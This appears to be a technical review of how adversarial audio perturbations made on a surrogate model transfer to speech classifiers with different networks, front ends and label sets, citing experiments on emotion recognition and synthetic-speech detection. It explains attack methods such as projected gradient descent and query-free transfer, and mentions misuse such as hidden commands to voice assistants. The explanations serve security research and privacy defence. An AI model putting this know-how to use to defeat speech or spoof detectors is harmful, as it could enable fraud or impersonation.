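# Transfer of Adversarial Perturbations to Speech Classifiers with Different Features and Classes

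## Speech classifiers, surrogates and adversarial perturbations

A speech classifier is a program that assigns a recording of speech one label, such as an emotion or a speaker's name, from a fixed list. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the recording, usually an added sound, that makes the classifier return the wrong label while a human listener still understands the same words. Most of the early work on such perturbations concerned images. In 2019, Abdoli, Hafemann and colleagues described such research on audio classifiers as quite recent in *Universal Adversarial Audio Perturbations*.

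Making an adversarial perturbation normally requires a model to test it on, but the model the attacker wants to mislead, the target, often belongs to someone else. The attacker then develops the perturbation on a different model, the surrogate, and hopes that it also misleads the target. If it does, the perturbation has transferred. Surprisingly, this can happen even when the two models use different networks, represent sound differently and choose from different sets of possible answers.

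### From waveform to label

Suppose somebody says "turn off the kitchen light" to a smart speaker in an irritated tone, and the company behind the device runs an emotion classifier on the recording. If the command lasts two seconds and is sampled 16,000 times per second, the recording contains 32,000 numbers. Audio files usually store these as 16-bit integers between −32,768 and 32,767, and software divides them by 32,768 to bring them between −1 and 1 (McLoughlin, Pham and colleagues, 2026, *Spectrogram features for audio and speech analysis*).

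*SoK* (Abdullah, Warren and colleagues, 2020), named after the security field's abbreviation for a survey that systematises knowledge, describes cleaning the audio first by finding the segments that contain speech and filtering out high frequencies. The front end then turns the waveform into features. It cuts the two seconds of audio into short overlapping frames and describes each frame by a few dozen numbers. For instance, frames that are 25 milliseconds long and start every 10 milliseconds give 198 frames.

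A neural network converts this table of numbers into one raw score per class. A last step, the softmax, turns the scores into positive values that add up to 1. For the irritated command, these might be 0.62 for angry, 0.21 for neutral, 0.09 for happy, and a total of 0.08 for five other emotions, so the classifier returns "angry". The eight emotions are its label set, and a perturbation succeeds if it makes any of the other seven score higher than "angry".

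Speaker recognition uses nearly the same methods to determine who is speaking. Speaker identification picks one person from a list, while speaker verification checks whether a voice belongs to the person it claims to be. In verification, the network condenses the utterance into a single vector, called an embedding, and the system accepts the speaker if that vector is close enough to one stored at enrolment. McLoughlin and colleagues point out that verification has to work for speakers who were not in the training data, so there is no fixed list of names. Synthetic-speech detection has two labels, bona fide and spoofed, and much of the work on it relies on the ASVspoof challenges. The fifth edition, described in *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024), collected spoofed clips that contributors had tested on surrogate detectors, and it was the first to include adversarial attacks.

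A speech recogniser is a different kind of target from a speaker model, which outputs class scores and needs no decoder, because a recogniser has to produce text. Abdullah and colleagues describe a design in which the network gives a probability for every character in every 20-millisecond frame. Picking likely characters frame by frame produces strings like "llo-ockk", so a decoder must search through possible sequences to arrive at "lock". Whisper, a public recogniser from OpenAI, chooses at each step from more than 50,000 tokens (words and pieces of words), a number that *TransferBreaker* (Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026) gives to contrast recognition with ordinary classification.

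A recogniser can therefore be partly wrong, whereas a classifier's answer on a single clip is either right or wrong. The usual measure of a recogniser's errors is word error rate (WER), the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions divided by the number of words spoken. If the kitchen command comes back as "turn of a chicken light", three of its five words are wrong and the WER is 60%. If it comes back as eight unrelated words, there are five substitutions and three insertions, and the WER is 160%.

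### What the front ends compute

The simplest front end is the spectrogram. The software first fades each frame in and out, because hard edges would smear energy into neighbouring frequencies. The overlap between frames makes up for the faded parts. A Fourier transform then measures the strength of every frequency in each frame. The software keeps the magnitudes, drops the phase (where each wave is in its cycle) and places the frames side by side. A 25-millisecond frame holds 400 samples here and yields 201 frequencies, 40 Hz apart.

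The mel spectrogram merges a spectrogram's frequency bins into fewer bands. Triangular filters each sum the energy around a centre frequency, and the centres are evenly spaced on the mel scale, m = 2595 · log10(1 + f/700), which imitates human pitch perception. The interval from 100 to 200 Hz covers about 133 mels, but the interval from 4,000 to 4,100 Hz covers only about 24, so the bands are narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones. Most systems then take the logarithm of each band's energy.

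Computing mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs) takes one more step. A discrete cosine transform rewrites the curve of log band energies as a sum of cosines, from slow to fast, and the front end keeps only the slower ones, which describe the curve's broad shape. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, trace the popularity of MFCCs to older statistical models that handled correlated inputs badly. Neural networks can handle correlated inputs, so log mel energies have been replacing MFCCs in speech recognition. Some emotion classifiers still use MFCCs, while others use log mel energies.

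Linear-frequency cepstral coefficients (LFCCs) are computed like mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs) but with evenly spaced filters, so they resolve high frequencies as finely as low ones. Two systems can also use the same type of feature with different settings. *Transferability of Adversarial Attacks on Synthetic Speech Detection* (2022) compares LFCC front ends that keep 60, 70 or 80 coefficients and MFCC front ends that keep 30, 40 or 80, and treats each as a separate feature.

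Chroma features come from music analysis. They assign all energy to the 12 pitch classes of the chromatic scale, so 220 Hz and 440 Hz, both an A, fall in the same bin. *A Novel Hybrid Deep Learning Technique for Speech Emotion Detection* (2025) uses three variants of them alongside MFCCs and log mel energies. *MF-GCN* (2025), a system for detecting depression, gives one reason to use them on speech, which is that they stay stable when speakers' pitches differ by an octave.

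Some classifiers instead take the raw waveform as input and learn their own filters in the first layers. Self-supervised speech models such as wav2vec 2.0 also start from the waveform. They learn from large amounts of unlabelled speech and turn each short stretch of sound into a long vector that also depends on the surrounding sound. A small classifier can use these vectors as features. In *Investigating the Impact of Word Informativeness on Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025), for example, the features are the mean and standard deviation of the model's last layer over a segment.

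For the kitchen command, with typical settings, the sizes work out as follows.

| Front end | Numbers for two seconds | What it drops |
|---|---|---|
| Raw waveform | 32,000 | nothing |
| Spectrogram | 201 × 198 | phase |
| Mel spectrogram, 64 bands | 64 × 198 | phase; detail in frequency, mostly high up |
| MFCC, 20 coefficients | 20 × 198 | the same, plus the fine shape of the mel spectrum |
| LFCC, 60 coefficients | 60 × 198 | phase; fine detail, evenly across frequencies |
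| Chroma | 12 × 198 | phase; the octave of each component |
| wav2vec 2.0, base size | 768 × 99 | learned in training, so the design does not reveal it |

### Perturbations and their budgets

An adversarial example is the sum x + δ of a recording x and a perturbation δ, where the classifier gets x right and x + δ wrong. Any wrong answer counts as success in an untargeted attack. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the wrong answer in advance, so if the target for an angry command is "calm", an output of "sad" is a failure. For speech recognisers, Abdullah and colleagues note that some targets are easier than others. For example, turning "lock" into "clock" may be easier than turning it into "open".

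An attack with no limit on δ is trivial, because loud enough noise makes any classifier fail. The limit, called the perturbation budget, is usually a bound on a norm, ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. The maximum norm limits the change in any single sample to ε, while the Euclidean norm limits the total energy of the change.

Many perturbations work on only one recording. A universal perturbation is a single δ that works on many, including recordings its maker never had. Abdoli and colleagues require that δ stay within the budget and change the classifier's prediction on at least a chosen share of all recordings of the relevant kind. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems* (2019) extends the idea to causing transcription errors in DeepSpeech, Mozilla's open-source recogniser. A perturbation can be universal without transferring to new models, and vice versa. Abdoli and colleagues call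 perturbations that are universal and also transfer "doubly universal".

Speech papers often state the budget as a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), with the perturbation as the noise:

SNR = 10 · log10(P_speech / P_perturbation),

where P is the average of the squared samples. Nafez and colleagues require at least 27 decibels. Since 10^2.7 is about 501, the speech must carry 501 times the power of the perturbation, or 22.4 times its amplitude. Take the kitchen command with a root-mean-square amplitude of 0.1, so a power of 0.01. The perturbation may then have a power of 0.01/501, about 0.00002, and the square root of that is 0.0045. Nafez and colleagues use this value as a cap on every sample, which is slightly stricter than the SNR itself: a perturbation only gets down to 27 decibels if it uses the full allowance everywhere. On the 16-bit scale the cap comes to 146 steps out of 32,768. Halving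 the perturbation's amplitude would add 6 decibels.

SNR is easy to compute but only loosely related to audibility. If the recording ran on for two more seconds of silence, with the perturbation still playing, the average speech power would halve and the SNR would fall to 24 decibels, though neither sound would have become louder or softer. Chen and colleagues object more generally that SNR measures the change to the signal but not how people perceive it. A steady tone stands out in a pause, but the same energy under a loud vowel may go unnoticed. Decibel figures from different papers may also measure different things. Abdoli and colleagues, for example, compute the level of the perturbation alone, and their formula would give −47 decibels for the example above.

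### Attack and protection

Most of this literature takes the attacker's perspective. Abdullah and colleagues mention a hidden command that makes a voice assistant carry out a bank transaction or unlock a door, and a recording altered so that a system mistakes the speaker for someone else.

Other researchers build perturbations to benefit the speaker. Testa, Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy against Real-Time Speech Emotion Detection via Acoustic Adversarial Evasion*, made a noise that hides a user's emotion from the company operating a smart speaker while the device still transcribes the command. An attack on a speech recogniser aims to make the transcript wrong, but this noise must leave it correct so that the device can follow the command. The perturbation can be untargeted because the user has no particular false emotion in mind, but it must be universal because it has to be ready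 before the user speaks.

The same techniques can serve either purpose. Abdullah and colleagues illustrate an attacker who has no information about the target with a caller who wants to keep a telephone surveillance system from transcribing the call.

### Three levels of access

With full access to the target (a white box), the maker can compute the gradient of the target's error with respect to the input. The gradient shows whether raising or lowering each of the 32,000 samples increases the error. Projected gradient descent, the standard method, moves every sample a tiny step in the direction that increases the error, trims the result back to the budget and repeats.

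An attacker without the target's weights may still be able to send it recordings and read its answers. With enough queries, the attacker can estimate the gradient or search by trial and error, but this is slow. An attack named Devil's Whisper needs about 1,500 queries and 4.6 hours, according to the overview by Abdullah and colleagues. Commercial services also tend to charge for each query, and a large number of queries may alert the operator. A service that returns only its top label reveals less than one that returns all its scores.

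The third possibility is no contact, where the maker sends nothing to the target before using the perturbation. In both methods above, the maker repeatedly tries a change, measures its effect on the target and adjusts. Without contact, the maker can still distort the sound without measuring the effect, but to optimise a perturbation they have to repeat these steps on a surrogate and rely on transfer.

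The term "black box" is ambiguous because papers use it both for targets that accept thousands of queries and for targets that accept none. "Query-free" is stricter and also excludes the common intermediate method of querying the target to train a surrogate that imitates it.

The maker of a perturbation can know a lot about the target classifier without having any contact with it. Nafez and colleagues assume that the target's owner started from a public model and trained it further, and that the maker uses the same public model as a surrogate. Testa and colleagues assume little more than that the emotion classifier uses the sound of the voice and not the transcript. Transfer is much more likely under the first set of assumptions.

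### How surrogate and target can differ

The designs of two models can differ in three ways. Their networks can differ in depth or type (convolutional, recurrent, transformer). Their features can differ because the models use different front ends, or different settings of the same one. Their classes can also differ, for example when one model classifies eight emotions and the other four. All three differences can occur together. Testa and colleagues developed their noise on a seven-layer network with MFCCs and eight emotions, and one of their targets used wav2vec features and four emotions.

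The training data are a fourth difference, and their effect is easy to mistake for that of another difference. Two networks with the same architecture, features and classes still end up with different weights, and so different boundaries between "angry" and "neutral", if they are trained on different recordings. In emotion recognition, confusing the effect of the data with that of the classes is hard to avoid, because each dataset has its own labels. The RAVDESS dataset has 24 actors speaking two sentences in eight emotions, while the part of the TESS dataset that Testa and colleagues used has two actresses speaking 200 utterances in five. A researcher who trains the surrogate on one and the target on the other changes the label set, the voices and the sentences at once, so any of these could explain a drop in transfer.

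Nafez and colleagues change almost nothing between the surrogate and the target except the training data. Their target starts with the surrogate's weights and then trains on up to 1,000 more hours of speech, using the same network and front end. Two separately trained models never share weights in this way, so strong transfer in this setting is weak evidence about transfer between such models.

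## Why a perturbation carries over from one model to another

Transfer needs an explanation when the surrogate and the target share no weights, because the perturbation was fitted only to the surrogate. Nearly all the explanations come from experiments on images, many of them small images such as handwritten digits. The mathematics also applies to sound, but the measured values may be different.

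### The first-order account

A classifier's loss measures how wrong it is on one recording. The usual choice is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label, so the irritated kitchen command, with 0.62 on "angry", has a loss of 0.48. Write ℓ for the target's loss and g for its gradient, a list of 32,000 slopes, one per sample. For a small perturbation δ,

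ℓ(x + δ) ≈ ℓ(x) + g · δ.

The dot product g · δ multiplies the change in each sample by the slope at that sample and adds up the results.

The maker cannot compute g, only the surrogate's gradient, ĝ. If the budget limits the Euclidean length of δ to ε, the best perturbation against the surrogate is, by the same approximation, a step of length ε along ĝ, so δ = ε ĝ/‖ĝ‖. Putting this into the target's formula gives

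rise in the target's loss ≈ ε · ‖g‖ · cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. A maker with full access would step along g itself, which makes the cosine 1 and the rise ε‖g‖. The cosine is therefore the share of the white-box effect that survives the transfer, as Demontis, Melis and colleagues showed in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018). The length of ĝ cancels out, so only the direction of the surrogate's gradient counts. (If the budget caps each sample instead, the maker uses only the signs of ĝ and the formula changes slightly.)

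For the kitchen command, a perturbation at an SNR of 27 decibels has a root-mean-square amplitude of 0.0045 and, over 32,000 samples, a length of 0.0045 · √32,000 ≈ 0.8. Suppose the target's gradient has length 2 and stays constant. An attacker with full access to the target can then raise the loss by 1.6, which lowers the probability of "angry" from 0.62 to 0.12. A transferred perturbation of the same size, with a cosine of 0.2 to the target's gradient, raises the loss by only 0.32. The probability of "angry" is then 0.45, probably enough for it to remain the top label. To raise the loss by 1.6, the transferred perturbation must be five times as large, which makes it 20 · log10(5) ≈ 14 decibels louder and lowers the SNR from 27 to 13 decibels.

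A perturbation can transfer despite poor alignment if the target model is sensitive enough. If the target's gradient had length 5, the quiet perturbation would raise the loss by 0.8 at the same cosine of 0.2, and the probability of "angry" would fall to 0.28.

A cosine of 0.2 is also much better than chance. A random direction in 32,000 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 1/√32,000, or 0.006, with any given gradient, and half the time it points the wrong way. By this account, a perturbation with a cosine of 0.2 has about 36 times the effect of random noise at the same level.

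### How well alignment predicts transfer

Demontis and colleagues tested their account on images of handwritten eights and nines. They trained six types of classifier, including linear models, neural networks and random forests (collections of decision trees), each in a more and a less complex version, and used separate images to train surrogates and targets. When the gradients of two models were better aligned, the best perturbations against each were more alike, and transferred perturbations produced error rates closer to those of a white-box attack. Experiments on malware detection showed the same pattern.

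*Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning for Power-System Attack Detection* (2026) found no such relation. The rank correlation between alignment and damage to the target was 0.20 (p = 0.70). That p-value corresponds to about six pairs of models, too few to detect anything but a very strong relation, and the paper attributes the differences in damage to an artefact of how one surrogate was fitted. The paper's stronger evidence is that perturbations no better aligned with two of the targets than random noise still changed those targets' outputs.

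One possible reason is that the cosine is computed at the original input, and gradients can change quickly as the input moves away from it. Jiang and Chen (2026), in *The Scissors Effect*, compared the gradient at an image with the gradients at copies whose pixels differed by at most 1/255 of the brightness range. The average cosine between them was 0.64, an angle of about 50 degrees, for ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, and 0.36 for Swin-B, a newer network. The attacks in the same paper could change each pixel by up to 16/255 on large photographs, so the original gradient becomes inaccurate long before the perturbation reaches its size limit. An attack that recomputes the gradient at every step adapts to changes in the surrogate's gradient, but the target's gradient may change differently. Demontis and colleagues expect the linear formula to hold for larger perturbations only if the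 model is linear or its loss has little curvature.

Random forests have no useful gradient, but perturbations from other models still misled them in the digit experiments. One tree classified an image as an eight if a certain pixel was brighter than 0.002 and as a nine otherwise. The attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028, which changed the tree's output from nine to eight.

A speech recogniser's loss adds up errors over a whole sequence of characters or tokens, so a rise in the total does not indicate which words will change, or whether the decoded text will change at all. Nafez and colleagues still use the same linear approximation for recognisers. Their perturbations, made on a public model, raised the average word error rate of its fine-tuned descendants from 16.4% to 92.6%, so the approximation can be good enough when the aim is to cause any errors and the models are closely related.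 Making the target output a chosen sentence is much harder. If each of 20 characters had an independent 90% chance of carrying over, the full sentence would carry over about 12% of the time.

In 2020, Abdullah and colleagues found that optimised perturbations almost never transferred between speech recognisers. The perturbations failed to transfer even between two copies of the same system with identical architecture, data split, settings and random seeds. The paper points out that many recognisers use recurrent networks, which carry information from one moment to the next, so an attacker has to optimise the perturbation over all time steps at once.

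An attacker who makes a perturbation without querying the target cannot measure its alignment with the target in advance, but the target's owner can estimate the risk by building likely surrogates. In *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, Cox and Bunzel (2025) propose choosing these surrogates by centred kernel alignment (CKA), which scores from 0 to 1 how much two networks agree on which inputs are similar. The owner would attack the target with perturbations made on at least one surrogate with a high score (above about 0.55) and one with a low score (below about 0.35), then fit a regression to estimate the risk from other surrogates. Cox and Bunzel cite earlier work in which CKA helped to predict transfer between image models, but they report no new experiments, and the thresholds come from convolutional image networks.

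### Why separately trained models agree

Ian Goodfellow and colleagues offered an early explanation of why the gradients of two unrelated models should point in similar directions. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, summarises their argument that common neural networks behave almost linearly. The gradient of a linear model's score is its list of weights, which is the same for every input, and thousands of tiny changes that each follow the sign of a weight add up to a large change in the score. If models trained for the same task learn similar functions, their weights favour similar directions, and a perturbation along one of those directions should work on all the models.

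However, a perturbation can transfer between two models even if their best directions differ. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, counted how many mutually perpendicular directions raise the loss enough to cause an error. The squared cosines between a gradient and a set of perpendicular directions cannot add up to more than 1, so at most 1/α² of these directions can have a cosine of α or more with the gradient. For α = 0.2 the limit is 25, so in principle 25 surrogates with mutually perpendicular gradients could each have a cosine of 0.2 with the same target's gradient.

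Tramèr and colleagues found an average of 44 such directions per image on a surrogate network for handwritten digits, and about 25 of them also misled the target when both networks were fully connected. Random mixtures of these directions misled the surrogate 99% of the time and the target 89% of the time. When both networks were convolutional, they found 15 directions on the surrogate and only 2 transferred, although random mixtures still misled the target 63% of the time. *PubDef* (2023) checked whether 264 perturbed versions of an image share a small set of directions. The three images it shows give some evidence of this for perturbations made on adversarially trained models, which are trained on perturbed examples to make them harder to mislead.

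Tramèr and colleagues also measured how far they had to move from an image before each model's prediction changed. In most cases this distance was larger than the gap between the two models' boundaries, so a perturbation that goes well past the surrogate's boundary will usually cross the target's as well. When the target was adversarially trained, the distance to the surrogate's boundary averaged 1.64 and the gap averaged 0.63. The perturbations had a length of 5.

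An attacker can even find a perturbation that transfers without using a surrogate model. The difference between the average image of a three and the average image of a seven is a direction that depends only on the data. Shifting the digits along it cut the accuracy of a linear classifier from 98.2% to 39% and that of a deep network from 99.3% to 43%. The accuracy of a convolutional network fell less, from 99.9% to 76%.

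Two models can both be easy to mislead without perturbations transferring between them. In the same paper, Tramèr and colleagues altered two central pixels in every image so that they had opposite signs in a three and equal signs in a seven. A linear model cannot use this clue, because neither pixel is informative on its own, but a quadratic model can. Before the alteration, perturbations transferred between the two models more than 60% of the time. Afterwards, each model was still easy to mislead, but the perturbations no longer transferred, because the models had learned different clues.

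Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, attribute transfer to features that models share. For a task with two labels, y = +1 and y = −1, they call a function f a useful feature if the average of y · f(x) is clearly positive, meaning that f tends to agree with the label. The feature is robust if this average stays positive under the worst allowed perturbation, and non-robust if a small perturbation can cancel or reverse it. A non-robust feature in speech might be a faint spectral detail that accompanies anger throughout a dataset but that no listener notices. Training leads a model to use any feature that predicts the label, so two models trained on similar data are likely to learn many of the same non-robust features.

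To test this, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each image in a training set until a network assigned it to a wrong class, then relabelled it with that class. To a person, the new labels were wrong. Yet when the wrong classes were chosen at random, a new network trained on these images correctly classified 63.3% of ordinary test images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. When all images of one class received the same wrong label, learning from the visible content would have led to wrong answers, but the network still got 43.7% right. The perturbations must therefore have contained real information about the classes.

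Ilyas and colleagues then trained five architectures on a set of this kind made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's perturbations more often misled the architectures that learned more from the set. Five architectures are a small sample, but an experiment by Preetum Nakkiran, which the paper cites, also fits this pattern. He constructed perturbations that do not transfer, and a network could not learn to classify from them. His result also means that some adversarial examples exploit something other than shared features.

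Researchers disagree about how separate the fragile features are from the ones people notice. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that both kinds rely on the same underlying patterns. If that is also true of speech, a perturbation that sounds like meaningless noise may still act partly on the audible signs of an emotion.

### Why a simple surrogate can do better

A surrogate may not need to be as powerful as the target. If networks are almost linear, a simple model already gives roughly the right direction for the perturbation. The argument from shared features also favours a simple model, because it has room only for the clues that predict the label best, which other models have probably learned too. A complex model learns those clues along with quirks of its own training data, and an optimiser will exploit the quirks whenever they raise the loss faster. But a surrogate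 can also be too simple, like the linear model that could not detect the altered pixels.

Demontis and colleagues describe the disadvantage of complex surrogates in terms of variance. If retraining a surrogate on a fresh sample of the same kind of data changes its loss a lot at a given input, a perturbation that reaches a peak of that loss may have found one that no other model has. In their digit experiments, the less complex versions were better surrogates on average, even with only a fifth of the training data, but perturbations made on them had to be larger to mislead any classifier. Among targets, the more complex version of a classifier tended to have larger gradients and was easier to mislead.

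A simple surrogate here is one whose loss is smooth, and it may have as many layers as a complex one. Demontis and colleagues varied complexity mainly by changing how strongly training penalised large weights, and they warn against comparing the complexity of different learning algorithms.

Jiang and Chen's experiments support this reading. Adversarial training makes gradients steadier, and they tested how well attacks transferred to Swin-B from six versions of the same ResNet-50 that differed in the size of the perturbations used in that training.

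| Largest perturbation in the surrogate's training (in 255ths of the brightness range) | Perturbed images that Swin-B misclassified |
|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 41.2% |
| 0.5 | 88.4% |
| 1 | 86.0% |
| 2 | 78.4% |
| 4 | 62.2% |
| 8 | 44.4% |

With the network size unchanged, a little adversarial training more than doubled the error rate, but stronger training removed most of that increase. Jiang and Chen cite earlier work that explains the decline as a trade-off in which more adversarial training makes the surrogate smoother but also makes its gradients less like those of an ordinary target.

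*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) reports results that seem to conflict with this. It ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by how well they resisted white-box attacks, drew one at random from each tenth of the ranking, and used these ten as surrogates. Resistance was not clearly related to transfer, with correlations between −0.5 and 0.5. But ten models are too few to rule out a moderate relation, and a correlation coefficient can miss an effect that rises and then falls. The ten models presumably differed in many other ways too, whereas the six versions of ResNet-50 shared one architecture and one training method.

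The small speech emotion classifier of Testa and colleagues may be smoother than a large self-supervised model, but its depth of seven layers is not enough to show that it is smoother or a better surrogate.

### Masking: a route that needs no matching gradients

A perturbation can also mislead a classifier by masking the evidence it uses. Suppose irritation raises the energy of a voice by 6 decibels in one mel band, which is about four times the power, and a noise has ten times the power of the calm voice in that band. If the calm voice has a power of 1, the total power with the noise is 1 + 10 = 11 for the calm voice and 4 + 10 = 14 for the irritated one. The noise reduces the difference from 6 decibels to about 1. Any classifier that relies on this band loses most of its evidence, whatever its weights, architecture or gradient.

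Such a noise must be louder to cover more of the speech. If the band contains 1% of the speech power, the noise needs 10% of the total speech power, which gives an overall SNR of 10 decibels. At 27 decibels, the noise could cover only bands that together contain about 0.02% of the speech power, so a very quiet perturbation can mask very little of the speech. In the earlier example, however, a perturbation with a cosine of 0.2 had to be made louder, to an SNR of 13 decibels, to match a white-box attack. At that level, masking is a serious alternative explanation.

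The closest evidence in the speech literature concerns attacks on feature extraction. Abdullah and colleagues describe attacks that use signal processing to exploit differences between what the front end extracts and what people hear. These attacks depend less on the model and work well even when the attacker has little access to it. They differ from masking, but both act on something many systems share.

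A noise optimised on a surrogate does not necessarily work through gradients. If the noise is allowed to be loud, the easiest way to mislead the surrogate may be to mask an acoustic cue, and the noise will then transfer to any target that needs the same cue. Distinguishing these possibilities requires comparing the noise with both random noise and noises made on other surrogates.

| How the noise works | Random noise with the same level and spectrum | Noise of the same level made on another surrogate |
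|---|---|---|
| Gradients that happen to align | much weaker | success depends on the surrogate |
| A direction set by the data, such as a difference between class averages | much weaker | similar success if the data are similar |
| Masking | about as effective | about as effective if it covers the same bands |

To test for masking, the random noise needs to match the perturbation's energy in each frequency band and at the same times, not just its overall level. White noise spreads its energy evenly over all frequencies, so it may fail to mask an important band that noise of the same total power would mask if concentrated in that band. Masking therefore remains possible even if white noise is harmless.

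An easier check for a perturbation made for one recording is to subtract it instead of adding it. Its level and spectrum stay the same, so it should mask the speech about equally well, but g · δ changes sign in the first-order formula, so the target's loss should fall. The check is of little use for universal noise, because the noise's phase relative to the speech differs between recordings, and reversing its sign makes little difference to features that discard phase.

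## What changes when the features differ

The first-order account uses 32,000 slopes, one for each sample of the kitchen command. In most speech classifiers, the loss depends on the samples only through the features the front end computes. The front end therefore limits which perturbations a surrogate can produce and which ones affect a target.

### The gradient passes through the front end

Call the front end F, so that the features are z = F(x), and write h for the gradient of the loss with respect to z. By the chain rule, the gradient at the waveform is

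g = Jᵀ h.

J is the front end's Jacobian, a table with one row per feature and one column per audio sample. Each entry is the rate at which one feature changes as one sample changes. With 20 MFCCs in each of 198 frames, J has 3,960 rows and 32,000 columns. Multiplying Jᵀ by h adds up the rows of J, weighting each by how strongly the loss depends on that feature.

A surrogate's gradient is therefore always a mixture of the rows of its own Jacobian. If a change to the waveform moves none of the features, it has no part in this mixture, and the attack has no reason to make it. For instance, a surrogate whose front end discards everything above 4,000 Hz gives no guidance on higher frequencies, even if the target depends on them. (Attacks that use only the signs of the slopes do add some energy there, but only as a by-product.)

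With subscripts s for the surrogate and t for the target, a small step along the surrogate's gradient changes the target's loss in proportion to

g_t · g_s = h_tᵀ J_t J_sᵀ h_s.

The product J_t J_sᵀ in the middle has an entry for each pair of target and surrogate features. An entry is large if the same changes to the waveform move both features, and zero if the features respond to unrelated changes. Two networks can therefore depend on their features in similar ways and still have poorly aligned gradients at the waveform.

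Swapping the surrogate and target changes neither this number nor the cosine, so neither can explain why a perturbation transfers from model A to B but not from B to A. B may have larger gradients or be less confident than A, or the perturbations made on A may be louder than those made on B. The linear approximation may also fail.

### What the front ends have in common

A magnitude spectrogram differs from a waveform mainly in that it omits phase. Within one frame, adding a wave with the same frequency as a speech component and 1% of its amplitude raises the magnitude at that frequency by 1% if the two waves are in step. If the added wave lags by a quarter of a cycle, the amplitudes combine like the short sides of a right triangle, and the magnitude rises by only 0.005%. The output of a model that receives magnitudes therefore has almost no slope in the direction of the lagging wave, but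 a waveform model's output may have a steep one.

A spectrogram still contains indirect information about phase because its overlapping frames must be consistent with each other. The spectrogram of the kitchen command has 39,798 numbers, more than the 32,000 audio samples, while the mel spectrogram has only 12,672. The mel spectrogram has 64 bands up to 8,000 Hz, and a filter near 7,000 Hz is about 600 Hz wide, so it covers about 15 of the spectrogram's frequencies. Moving a little energy from one of these frequencies to the next changes the spectrogram but hardly changes the mel energies.

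With the same framing, the spectrogram is computed from the waveform, the mel spectrogram from the spectrogram, and the MFCCs from the mel spectrogram. A perturbation that changes the MFCCs must therefore change the spectrogram too, but many changes to the spectrogram may barely affect the MFCCs. Other things being equal, perturbations should transfer more easily from an MFCC surrogate to a spectrogram target than in the opposite direction. LFCCs are also computed from the spectrogram, so they should have much in common with MFCCs, except at high frequencies, where the mel filters are wide.

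The loss of phase in MFCCs does not by itself prevent perturbations from transferring from an MFCC surrogate to a waveform target. If the target's gradient were spread evenly over all 32,000 waveform directions, the best linear combination of 3,960 independent rows of the MFCC Jacobian would have a cosine similarity of √(3,960/32,000), or about 0.35, with that gradient. A real surrogate's gradient will not be the best combination, so its similarity will be lower.

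### Perturbing the features or the sound

An attacker can backpropagate the gradient to the waveform and change the samples directly, so the result is already a sound. The attacker can instead change the features from z to z + η, which involves optimising fewer numbers but then requires finding a sound with those features. For MFCCs, many different sounds may have the same features. For a spectrogram, there may be no matching sound, because overlapping frames share samples and an arbitrary edit can make the frames inconsistent.

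The missing phase is another obstacle to rebuilding the waveform. An attacker who has the original recording can reuse its phase. Otherwise, the attacker can estimate the phase with the Griffin-Lim algorithm, which starts from a guess and combines it with the desired magnitudes to build a waveform. The algorithm then computes that waveform's spectrogram, keeps the new phase, restores the desired magnitudes and repeats.

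Koerich, Esmaeilpour and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Representation Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, measured the error that both methods introduce on music. Rebuilding unperturbed spectrograms with the original phase gave an SNR above 90 decibels relative to the original recording. Rebuilding mel spectrograms with Griffin-Lim gave only 8.7 decibels, so the rebuilding error had more than a tenth of the music's power. The perturbations of the mel spectrograms were far quieter than this error, with SNRs of 42 to 44 decibels. Koerich and colleagues therefore did not test whether these perturbations transferred to a waveform model.

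Rebuilding audio from altered features can also weaken the perturbation. *Practical Attacks on Voice Spoofing Countermeasures* (2021) altered spectrograms to mislead one synthetic-speech detector, turned them back into sound and tested the audio on other detectors. The success rates were barely higher than those of rebuilt audio without a perturbation, and the paper attributes this to the rebuilding, which shrank the changes. Testa and colleagues avoid the problem by constructing their emotion-masking noise directly as sound.

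### Synthetic-speech detectors with four front ends

The most systematic comparison of features is *Transferability of Adversarial Attacks on Synthetic Speech Detection*, by Jiacheng Deng and colleagues. They used data from the ASVspoof 2021 challenge, training on 2,580 bona fide and 22,800 spoofed clips and testing on 24,844. Models that took LFCCs, MFCCs or spectrograms as input used a ResNet, and the LFCC and MFCC models also received the changes in the coefficients over time. Models that took the raw waveform used RawNet, which was designed for that input. Average test accuracy was between 99.0% and 99.9% for every type of feature.

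The attack aimed to make the detectors accept spoofed clips as bona fide. It changed the waveform by projected gradient descent, with 40 steps of 0.001 per sample and a stated bound of 0.08 on the total change. It succeeded on the surrogates themselves 92.5% of the time on average. The transfer success rates for clips of 64,600 samples (about four seconds) were as follows.

| Surrogate | LFCC target | MFCC target | Spectrogram target | Waveform target |
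|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFCC, 70 coefficients | same model | 1.0 | 0.98 | 0.0 |
| MFCC, 40 coefficients | 1.0 | same model | 0.99 | 0.0 |
| Spectrogram, 2,048-point transform | 0.96 | 0.97 | same model | 0.0 |
| Waveform | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.99 | same model |

Changing the target's front-end settings usually made little difference. The same MFCC perturbations misled models with 30 or 80 coefficients, and models with other LFCC or spectrogram settings, at rates of at least 0.99. Perturbations from the spectrogram surrogate did worst on the model with 30 MFCCs, at 0.74, and those from the waveform surrogate reached only 0.22 on that model. These results fit the expectation that transfer is easier from MFCCs to spectrograms than the other way around, since a front end with few coefficients discards more of what the other surrogates change.

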